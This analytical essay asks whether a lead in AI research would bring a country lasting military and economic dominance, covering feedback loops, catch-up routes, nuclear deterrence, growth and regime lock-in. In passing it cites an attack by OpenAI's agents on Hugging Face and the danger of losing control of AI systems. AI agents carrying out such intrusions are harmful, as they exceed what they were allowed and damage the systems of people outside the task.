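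Ord's paper contains a reply to the point about chess. Researchers measure chess programs with Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Programs that have improved linearly in Elo have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, so a straight line on the Elo scale doesn't by itself show that progress is slow. Thorstad's other reasons don't depend on the choice of scale, and the evidence from chips is hard to dismiss.

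A shortage of computing power might be the most important bottleneck. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A hundred thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting for results. Nobody knows how far better thinking could make up for fewer experiments, and one attempt to measure this was inconclusive. Some improvements to algorithms also seem to give their full benefit only in larger training runs, which need more chips.

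This bottleneck would slow a leader down, but it wouldn't necessarily help its rivals. If progress depends mainly on chips, the developer with the most chips has an advantage that others can't copy. The United States has far more computing power than China, so a chip shortage could make an intelligence explosion less likely and also make it harder for China to catch up. A leader can also spend the extra money its better models earn on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think AI companies already benefit from this loop, which doesn't require AI to do any research.

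### Pulling away without an explosion

Rejecting the most explosive forecasts still leaves open who would pull ahead. Ord notes that AI could make research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, and the world would still get a decade of progress every year. The ECI example assumed no more than this constant speedup.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, made a related argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He was answering people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth spread across many projects. They thought another project would always be only slightly behind the leader, and that coalitions would form to balance the leader's power.

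Kokotajlo accepted the comparison but supposed that AI would make everything happen 10 to 100 times as fast. A lead of three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times, would equal 30 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. He thought nations with leads of that size had gained a decisive advantage in the past. A leading project could hold its lead partly by keeping its discoveries secret.

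The argument fails if discoveries also leak ten or more times as fast. A secret that once took three years to spread might then take a few months, and the leader would be no further ahead than before. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed" and advised against including the original post in a collection of the best writing of 2019. The post's question of whether copying would speed up as much as invention still matters for any fast transition.

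### How much research AI does in 2026

AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from pasting in short pieces of chatbot code to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025, and each person's code output has risen eightfold.

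More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because people may write longer programs or try more ideas that fail. In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, reporting that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised what Claude did, and Anthropic used its own models to rate what share of all the work Claude led. The company has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

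OpenAI's researchers also rely on AI much more than they used to. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February and about $600 a day by late August. This shows that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth paying for, but not how much they speed up research.

The results of an experiment by METR were less impressive. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, with each further 1% taking roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the models made only small contributions.

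*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Commentators have noticed that the agents mostly find the easy improvements. Once a developer has used its agents to collect these, progress might slow again until it has better agents.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They combine three quantities:

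- how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort grows
- how much more capable models become when algorithms get more efficient
- how much more productive research becomes when models get more capable

By one estimate, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so doubling one roughly doubles the other. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The feedback loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research productivity, which requires productivity to rise by about 15% per point.

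They have almost no direct evidence on the third quantity, so they estimate it roughly. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive, and its models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on engineering work was not clearly above zero. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point, well below 15%. At 9%, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise research productivity by only about half, so the extra progress would die away.

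Both percentages are uncertain, so the result is less secure than it looks. The engineers probably overestimated their gains. In a METR survey, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. But another estimate in the paper puts annual growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough.

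The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If most of the gain came near the end of that period, the current figure could be above 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, said an acceleration might fade for several reasons, but the evidence for any one of them was not overwhelming.

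Fast progress might also be limited to certain kinds of work. Computers can check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise making programs faster without human help. It is harder to check whether a long-term research plan is wise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in areas such as software and mathematics. A developer could move far ahead in these areas but stay close to its rivals in fields where results are harder to check, including some that matter in war and trade.

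### How followers catch up

A follower doesn't have to rediscover everything the leader knows. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. People also take what they know to new companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for first place.

Open models also help rivals keep up. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone with enough chips can run the model and build on it. Developers who keep their weights private can still lose some of their advantage through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than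 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Theft of the weights would close the gap most abruptly, because the thief would have the leader's model. A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights described 38 ways to attack them. But the thief would get the model only as it was on the day of the theft. If the leader improves by 150 ECI points a year, a stolen model is about 12 points behind after a month. The thief could use it to automate its own research, and how well that worked would depend on how many chips the thief had. Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories is strongest when applied to theft, because one theft at the start of an intelligence explosion could remove most of the leader's advantage.

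These routes keep the lags short. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That lag roughly matches the few months Tuquero's sources gave and is shorter than the one to two years Astral Codex Ten inferred from computing power.

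The lead also changes quickly. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 53 points each. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led alone with 58. The best open model on the index, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 46.3, according to Xiaomi.

### What short lags can't tell us

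The short lags between AI developers today are good evidence that an early lead does not automatically grow. Companies with similar resources have repeatedly overtaken one another, and Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier despite having far fewer chips. This record also counts against the view that the current leader has already won.

Delays measured in months are weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research, because the same delay would mean a larger gap in capability. A seven-month delay is a gap of about 9 ECI points at the present pace and almost 90 at ten times that pace. The follower could stay seven months behind and still trail its rival by much more than GPT-4 trails GPT-6 Astra.

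Rivals might also lose some of their ways of catching up. A competitor can distil only a model that it can use, and a company with an AI system that is very good at research might keep it for its own work. The company might also stop publishing its research. If AI systems made most of the discoveries, fewer employees would understand those discoveries well enough to take them to another employer. A company that has stopped releasing its best models could therefore have a longer lead than the short lags between released models suggest.

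Other changes would help the follower. It would know that automating AI research was possible, and perhaps roughly how the leader had done it, which would save it from many dead ends. Its own AI could study whatever the leader published and search for weaknesses in the leader's security. None of the 2026 evidence shows whether copying or invention would speed up more.

A large temporary gap is therefore plausible, but a permanent one is less so. For rivals never to catch up, the feedback loop would have to become much stronger than available estimates suggest, and the leader would need a lasting advantage in chips or secrecy. Without such an advantage, a leader four months ahead has about four months to turn its better AI into some other kind of power before the follower has AI as good as the leader's was at the start of that period.

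## Would a lead in AI bring military and economic dominance?

A country with the world's best AI would still have to turn it into weapons, wealth or influence before it could dominate anyone. Its rivals would meanwhile improve their own AI and strengthen their defences. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the leader to achieve dominance within a few years, even over a country with nuclear weapons. Much of the dispute is about nuclear weapons, because the United States and China both have them.

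### The Gulf War comparison

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the outcome to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that let crews see further at night and in dust storms.

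Aschenbrenner infers that superintelligence would be decisive if it put its owner a few decades ahead, even without any miraculous inventions. He imagines AI compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade, a little over ten times the usual speed. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same gap as in the Gulf War. A four-month lead would equal only about three years. For four months to match the Gulf War gap, progress would have to run 60 to 90 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a few months might be enough relies more on weapons that need little manufacturing, such as superhuman hacking, than on the comparison with Iraq.

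The comparison also leaves out the time it takes to build and deploy weapons. By 1991 the coalition had built its aircraft and bombs and trained people to use them. It spent months moving its forces to the region and more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground war began. A country that has just built superintelligence might have brilliant designs but the same ships and aircraft as the year before.

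Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years: six for research and design, and four for building factories, producing the weapon and training soldiers. If AI makes research and design 100 times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest, the weapon still takes just over four years, so the whole process is only about two and a half times as fast. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up the factories too, but today's factories would have to build the first of those robots.

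Iraq's technology also did not improve during the war, whereas a rival in an AI race would keep improving its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering AI systems by capability level. A country with level 30 AI might easily defeat one with level 15 AI, but it might not defeat one with level 29 AI. On this view, dominance depends on how far ahead the leader is rather than on reaching a particular level. A fast intelligence explosion could create a large enough lead, though nobody knows whether one will happen.

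Winning the Gulf War didn't give the coalition control of Iraq, either. Saddam Hussein remained in power for another 12 years. When the United States removed him in 2003, its soldiers faced years of insurgency despite their better weapons. This history doesn't settle what superintelligence could do, since an army of robots might be better at occupying a country than an army of people. But the Gulf War is much stronger evidence about how quickly a technological lead can destroy an army in the desert than about whether it helps the winner rule the people afterwards.

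The biggest difference is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If Saddam Hussein had been able to destroy several American cities, better tank sights would not have protected them.

### Four routes to disarming a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that could survive an enemy's first attack. If each side knows the other could still retaliate, neither has much to gain by striking first, which is the idea behind mutual assured destruction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that military planners have nevertheless long considered a "counterforce" attack, a nuclear strike to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces. The worry is that a large enough lead in AI would make such an attack practical.

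Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably disarm a nuclear power. Better sensors and analysis might find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of tiny drones might slip across the border and sabotage weapons on the ground. Missile defences might shoot down any missiles the enemy still launched, especially if robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each one. AI might also hack military systems, or discover a way to deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance.

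The political scientist James Fearon argues against this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He thinks AGI is unlikely to make a country highly confident that it could disarm a rival whose nuclear forces are well arranged. The threatened country would respond, and many of its options don't require AGI.

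| Route | What AI might add | Countermeasures Fearon names |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and destroying weapons | Better sensors and faster analysis | Decoys, hidden stores of weapons, bombers kept in the air |
| Missile defence | Better targeting and more interceptors | Missiles that change course unpredictably, decoys, undersea drones, bombs smuggled in beforehand |
| Cyberattack | New ways into command systems | Stricter separation from outside networks, printed tables of random codes, missiles that need no contact after launch |

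Tiny drones would face some of the same problems. They would have to tell real weapons from decoys, and most would be useless against a submarine in the middle of the Pacific.

Submarines matter most to this argument because they are hard to find. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, accept that AGI might disarm an arsenal but call this "far from obvious". Seawater limits what sensors can detect, however good their software, and a hacker can't reach a weapon with no network connection. A paper published by OpenAI considers what would happen if undersea sensing progressed ten times as fast. Deterrence might hold for years while sensors improved, then weaken quickly once they could track most of a country's submarines, so the past reliability of submarines is only limited evidence about their future.

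Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where hostile navies could not reach them. Countries have already gone to great lengths to protect their ability to retaliate. Russia's worry about American missile defence, for example, seems to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances on its own.

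Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, who argues that even a superintelligent computer couldn't reliably combine data from enough sensors to find every weapon, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly for any computer to work through. This argument may not apply to real arsenals, since a problem that is impossible to solve in general can still be manageable in a particular case, for instance if a navy has only a few submarines and they follow predictable routes. Fearon's own claim is weaker and easier to defend. He says an attacker couldn't reliably work out its chances, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right and nobody could rehearse the whole attack.

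The countermeasures have their own dangers. A missile that needs no contact after launch is hard to hack, but its owner can't call it back. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident, or start a war if somebody found it. An AI lead could therefore make nuclear war more likely without letting the leader dominate anyone.

Timing might be the weakest part of Fearon's case. A rival could quickly disconnect a command system or build decoys, but designing a new submarine takes many years. If AI gave the leader a disarming weapon within months, the rival might not respond in time. The leader would also need time to build sensors across whole oceans or make huge numbers of interceptors. The rival would have warning of some of this construction, though not of a purely digital attack.

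### How close to perfect a first strike must be

Disarming a nuclear power differs from most military tasks because even a very high success rate can end in disaster. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles. At that rate about three get through, which is a success for the defence if they carry conventional explosives, but three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

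Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and an attacker has the same chance of stopping each one, before or after launch. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 200 is the chance of stopping one, raised to the 200th power.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
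| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

If the attacker stops each warhead 99% of the time, it should expect to lose two cities and has only about a one in eight chance of losing none. To be 90% confident of escaping retaliation, it has to stop each warhead about 99.95% of the time. A larger arsenal makes this harder. Against 1,000 warheads, an attacker with a 99% success rate has practically no chance of stopping them all.

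An attacker could reach these figures without a perfect weapon. If a surprise attack destroyed 99% of the warheads and missile defences stopped 95% of the rest, together they would eliminate 99.95% of the warheads. Rates of 95% and 90% would not be enough, because they would eliminate only 99.5%, and the chance that nothing got through would drop to 37%.

The outcomes for different warheads might not be independent, and this matters most for cyberattacks. A hack of the central command system might work against every warhead or against none. If it had a 99% chance of working, the attacker would have a 99% chance of facing no retaliation and a 1% chance of facing all 200 warheads. The average number getting through would still be two, but a reckless leader might prefer those odds to almost certainly losing a city or two.

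This makes hacking the most worrying of the routes, although Fearon argues that it might not work alone because disabling a command system is temporary. The attacker would have to physically destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side repaired the system.

The attacker would also have to know its chances of success. A military can test an interceptor against a few missiles and practise following a submarine, but it can't test a full attack on the Chinese or American arsenal. If it calculated a 99.95% chance of success, the error in that calculation could be far larger than the remaining 0.05%. Even careful calculations can be badly wrong, as they were for the Castle Bravo nuclear test.

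Fearon doubts that many leaders would calmly plan such an attack. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Even a moderate improvement in one country's chances of disarming the other could make that fear worse, and a belief that the rival was about to gain permanent dominance would add to it.

### Weapons nobody has foreseen

Countermeasures work against threats somebody has thought of, but a superintelligence might find a method no human has imagined, and its owner could use it before anyone else understood what was happening. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* takes this possibility seriously and quotes a report that likens a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

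Hernán Cortés took about two years to defeat the Aztecs, and he relied on thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic, so the conquest is a less clear example than it seems. But the Aztecs could not have prepared for horses, guns or smallpox, which they had never encountered. The comparison does show that a list of known threats may leave out the most important one.

The atomic bomb is a more recent example. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb less than seven years later. A general in 1935 could hardly have planned a defence against it. But most of the Manhattan Project's money went into enormous plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and a superintelligence with an equally surprising idea might also need factories.

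Fearon compares some arguments about AGI to "Calvinball", a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If people can assume that AGI will do anything the laws of physics allow, including controlling the minds of a rival's leaders, no defence can work. He accepts that he has no answer to mass mind control, but points out that such power would also be a reason not to race. Nobody could safely trust their own government with it, since no court or election could hold the government to account.

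This is a good objection to assuming that superintelligence would be all-powerful, but the reply about unforeseen weapons holds if even one new weapon works. Fearon suggests some limits that would apply to any AI. It couldn't travel faster than light or predict a general's choice if he made it by tossing a coin in private. It also couldn't forecast a complicated event, such as whether a war will start in a given year, without information that nobody has. None of these limits rules out a new way of detecting submarines.

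Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that we can't predict what a "wonder weapon" would look like, almost by definition. That makes it hard to test whether AI could produce one, but some evidence would still be relevant. If AI systems began producing physical inventions that experts had considered impossible, that would be a reason to take the danger of unforeseen weapons more seriously. If their inventions still took years to develop and manufacture, a sudden military surprise would look less likely. Exercises in which AI tries to track submarines or break into isolated computers would be even more useful, although governments would probably keep the results secret.

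The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face provides a little evidence about AI's ability to hack, but Hugging Face does its business online, and a nuclear command system with no outside connection is a much harder target. The attack is a reason to check nuclear command systems carefully, but it doesn't show that AI could disable them.

Even the leaders of the country that owns the surprising weapon may not understand how it works, and they could not test it fully without revealing it. To use it, they would have to risk their cities on the AI's assurance that it would succeed. They might trust an AI that much if it had a long record of accurate predictions, but a system built a few months earlier in a rushed race would not have one.

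Still, nobody can rule out a disarming weapon. The earlier formula for enmity, which used invented numbers, gave about 67% for a government that was 90% confident in each of the first three links. If that government thought a lead had only a 20% chance of bringing dominance, but kept its confidence in the other two links, its enmity would fall to about 19%. It should then be far less willing to gamble on a race, though it would still have a serious reason to worry.

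### What a lead could win without disarming anyone

An army normally has to defeat its enemy's army before it can threaten the enemy's civilians. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy cities without winning any battles first, so even a country that is losing a war can do terrible damage to the winner. Fearon's example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. Yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not managed to coerce it into giving them up.

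Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the result may bid higher, even if its army is weaker. A government defending its existence would presumably run more risk than a foreign government trying to remove it. This makes it very hard for the leader in AI to conquer the United States or China.

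The auction is less reassuring when the prize is less than a country's survival. If China used AI to find and destroy American ships and air bases near Taiwan, the American president would have to decide whether to risk nuclear war over the island, and might decide not to. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize territory in this way. Azerbaijan's early use of drones similarly helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

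Most countries have no nuclear weapons. An AI leader could dominate those that had no nuclear-armed ally willing to protect them, and could perhaps persuade some nuclear-armed countries to abandon their promises to protect others. So a lead could bring enormous power over much of the world, even if it did not let the leader rule its main rival.

Losing allies and influence on this scale would be worse than losing some export markets, though it would not be world domination in Bostrom's sense. The earlier formula treated ordinary second place as 5% as bad as a disaster. If this loss were 20% as bad, the government that gave dominance a 20% chance would have an enmity of about 31% instead of 19%. A sceptic who shows that the leader couldn't conquer a nuclear power has therefore ruled out the most frightening outcome, but hasn't shown that coming second would do little harm.

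Better decisions alone may help less than people expect, even in these smaller conflicts. Perry World House's collection argues that brilliant generalship has fewer chances to win a modern war than a simple projection would suggest, and that speed also has limits. An AI might plan an attack in a second, but ships still need days to cross an ocean and guns still need shells. The advantage should be largest where the weapons are also fast, as in cyberattacks and missile defence.

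### Could one economy outgrow the rest?

A leader might not need a surprise weapon if its economy became much larger than everyone else's. Aschenbrenner thinks that economic growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year once robots can do physical work, and that within a decade the leading countries would far outproduce the others. They could then build millions of interceptors and billions of drones.

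Growth this fast is impossible today partly because there are too few workers. A company can buy twice as many machines, but it can't easily find twice as many people to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could make workers as well as machines. If robots and their equipment produced goods each year worth 60% of their cost, and their owners spent half of that on more robots and equipment, the economy would grow by 30% a year, ignoring wear and tear. Growth would speed up if AI research also made each generation of robots better.

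If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after ten years. The faster one will have grown to almost 14 times its original size, and the slower one by about a third. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. If it grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce half of world output after about five years and more than three quarters after ten.

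These figures assume that nobody else automates for a decade. If the slower country also reached 30% growth after two years, the leader's advantage would stop growing at about 1.6 to 1. A seven-month delay, the average lag of Chinese AI models behind American ones, would leave the leader only about 15% ahead. As with the AI systems themselves, a short delay leads to a permanent divergence only if growth keeps accelerating or the leader can stop others from following.

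Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers what would happen once AI outperformed humans at most tasks. More than half gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years. Economic growth might not keep up. Rendall and colleagues say that comparable growth would require overcoming limits on physical resources, and that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

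If an economy's energy use grew along with its output, ten years of 30% annual growth would require about 14 times as much energy. Supplying it would mean building power stations and transmission lines, and mining the copper for them. Robots could help with construction, but a new mine also needs a deposit worth mining, permission to dig and roads to carry the metal away. A country could save energy by growing mainly in software and services, but the kind of growth that brings military power is likely to need a lot of steel and electricity.

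These bottlenecks might help China even if the United States built AGI first. Aschenbrenner notes that in the past decade China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, while American projects can wait years for permits. China also accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. If AI made design much easier, the ability to build things would become more valuable, and a rival might build faster than the country with the best AI.

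RAND researchers have tried to model some of these feedbacks in an economy with a leader and a follower. In their model, a country with better technology uses AI more widely and learns from that use how to improve the technology. The resulting income pays for more hardware, so a small lead could grow. The researchers vary how quickly investment can expand and how strictly hardware limits the use of AI, because a hardware shortage could slow this cycle.

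An economy ten times as large as a nuclear-armed rival's would not necessarily give a country control over that rival. The American economy is far more than ten times as large as North Korea's, but invading North Korea is still not safe. Economic growth matters for dominance mainly if the leader can use it to buy an effective defence, or if smaller countries come to depend on its goods and money.

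### Adoption in armies and economies

People have to put AI to use before it can change a war or an economy. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. They conclude that these technologies affect military power broadly but slowly, and often indirectly, by first making a country's whole economy more productive, which later lets it make more and better weapons. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, this view makes rapid military dominance through AI rather unlikely, since an army would still need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced comparatively slowly.

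Slow adoption can still leave some countries ahead of others. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies can reinforce existing gaps between armies, and they reject the prediction that these technologies spread quickly to armies everywhere and narrow the differences. A country that is good at spreading AI through its economy might gain a lasting military advantage over one that is bad at it, even if the other country invented the best system.

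This makes "who gets to AGI first" a less useful question than it sounds. At a January 2026 panel reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants contrasted American companies' emphasis on breakthroughs with China's "AI Plus" strategy, which aims to spread AI through existing industries. According to the Cipher Brief article, the decisive military advantage may go to whichever country can equip its forces with AI fastest, and the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model. Most current estimates put the American lead at less than a year.

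AGI might spread faster than electricity did, because it could itself do some of the work of adoption. A factory owner in 1900 had to hire engineers and redesign the building before electric motors were much use. An AGI could study a company, rewrite its software and train its staff. The slow spread of earlier technologies may therefore be a poor guide to how fast AGI would spread, particularly in jobs that people do entirely on computers.

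Fearon argues that people would still delay the adoption of new weapons. Even if AGI designed an excellent swarm of drones, an army would have to make thousands of decisions about production, training and command. Different parts of the army would want different things, and some would hide information to get their way. Better advice from AGI wouldn't remove these conflicts. But a dictator might overrule the competing parts of the army, and a country at war often adopts weapons much faster than in peacetime, so the delay could be shorter in the cases that matter most.

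Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI would bring a strategic surprise only if a military had built AGI applications into the forces it uses. A secret model in a laboratory might give its owner good advice and powerful hacking tools, but it wouldn't give the navy new ships.

Jacob Stokes brings the military and economic arguments together in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from August 2026. He assumes that AGI arrives and asks how it would change the balance between the United States and China. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian newspaper article about the report, lists the five ways he identifies:

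- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- the danger of losing control of AI systems
- wider political effects

Stokes's central finding is that getting AGI first would not automatically make a country dominant. Its government would have to convert AGI into growth, political influence or military strength. This helps organise the question but doesn't show how likely the government would be to succeed.

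A government that could use AI to persuade or deceive people abroad on a huge scale might weaken a rival without attacking its weapons. Fearon fears AI-assisted subversion, though he expects individuals and small groups to use it as well as states. Subversion could make a country distrustful and hard to govern, but it is much less clear whether it could make a rival government surrender, since frightened governments can restrict foreign media and cut communication links.

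Losing control of its AI could reverse a leading country's advantage. A country that connected powerful AI to its army and economy as quickly as possible would gain the most if the AI obeyed, but would also be the most exposed if it didn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about an intelligence explosion, which could widen the leader's advantage but also raise the risk of losing control of the AI. Adopting AI more slowly and carefully would be safer, but it would give the rival more time to catch up, negotiate, or steal the technology.

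## Would that dominance last?

No empire has been permanent so far. People who expect an empire built on AGI to be permanent think obedient AI could remove the causes of earlier collapses.

### What would have to last

"Permanent dominance" can mean that the winner could stop every rival AI programme indefinitely, that nobody inside the country could remove its rulers, or that the rulers' values would shape the world for generations. Any of these could be true without the others. North Korea's rulers seem fairly secure at home, but they can't stop other countries from developing AI. An American president whose country had the only AGI could still lose an election. A government can also fall while its values survive. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the American founders might turn out to have shaped the distant future, if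 the United States wins the race and builds AI that enforces their liberal ideas.

A country that has lost the race should care most about whether the winner can keep blocking its AI programme. If the loser can restart the programme, it might regain its independence regardless of who governs the winner. A coup or an election in the winning country might bring kinder rulers to power, but it wouldn't give the loser any means of defending itself.

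Lock-in usually means that those in power can keep their rule or values in place indefinitely. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses a looser definition, which MacAskill adopts. On this definition, a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if people were notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before that moment and are much less uncertain afterwards. A world led by China or the United States could change its laws and leaders many times and still be partly locked in, because the victory had narrowed the range of possible futures. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that a regime would last forever, but it gives less support to the winner-take-all belief, since a victory could affect the distant future even if the loser later recovered.

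### How regimes have ended

| Cause | Example | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Stalin, 1953 | Medicine or a digital copy keeps the ruler in power |
| A new generation thinks differently | Gorbachev's reforms in the 1980s | Rulers choose the values of their successors |
| Soldiers change sides | Romania, 1989 | Robots obey whatever they are told to do |
| The people revolt | Iran, 1979 | AI finds dissidents before they can organise |
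| A foreign army wins | Nazi Germany, 1945 | No foreign country is strong enough |

A ruler's death can change policy quickly. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the historian David Holloway calls Stalin's death the key event in ending the Korean War. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had instead uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

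Even a living dictator needs thousands of police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd. Aschenbrenner envisions robotic forces that wouldn't refuse, and AI systems loyal to the dictator that could assess every citizen individually with the help of nearly perfect lie detection. A human secret police can't watch everybody, and some of its officers will have friends among the people they watch.

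MacAskill thinks a dictator might eventually need very little surveillance. Most of the population would probably be AIs, which the regime could design to approve of its rule. With good enough technology, parents or governments might choose the preferences of human children too. This could freeze moral opinions even without a dictator, if each generation made sure the next one agreed with it.

*AGI and Lock-in* goes beyond the fate of one ruler and describes an institution that could preserve almost any set of goals. As MacAskill summarises the argument, a dominant power would take four steps:

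1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution, for instance by building all police and military robots to obey it. These systems also watch for anyone trying to build robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time, to check whether the AIs enforcing the constitution still have their original goals.

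MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, rather than having courts guess, because the original AGI would still be available to answer.

Storing copies protects very well against accidents. Suppose there are five, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and the regime replaces lost copies at the start of the next year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in any given year is one in ten billion. But a hidden flaw in the original would be in every copy, so more copies wouldn't protect against it.

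A new regime wouldn't need all this technology on its first day. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages (10,230 years) and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

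Ten thousand years is close enough to forever for any government deciding whether to race, and even a much shorter period would frighten the loser. The government in the earlier example, which is 90% confident in each of the first three links and treats temporary domination as 30% as bad as a disaster, has an enmity of about 69%. That falls to about 35% if it gives permanence only a 20% chance, and to about 19% if it instead gives only a 20% chance that a lead would bring dominance at all. Showing that an AI empire would eventually fall therefore reduces the acceptable risk less than showing that it would never arise.

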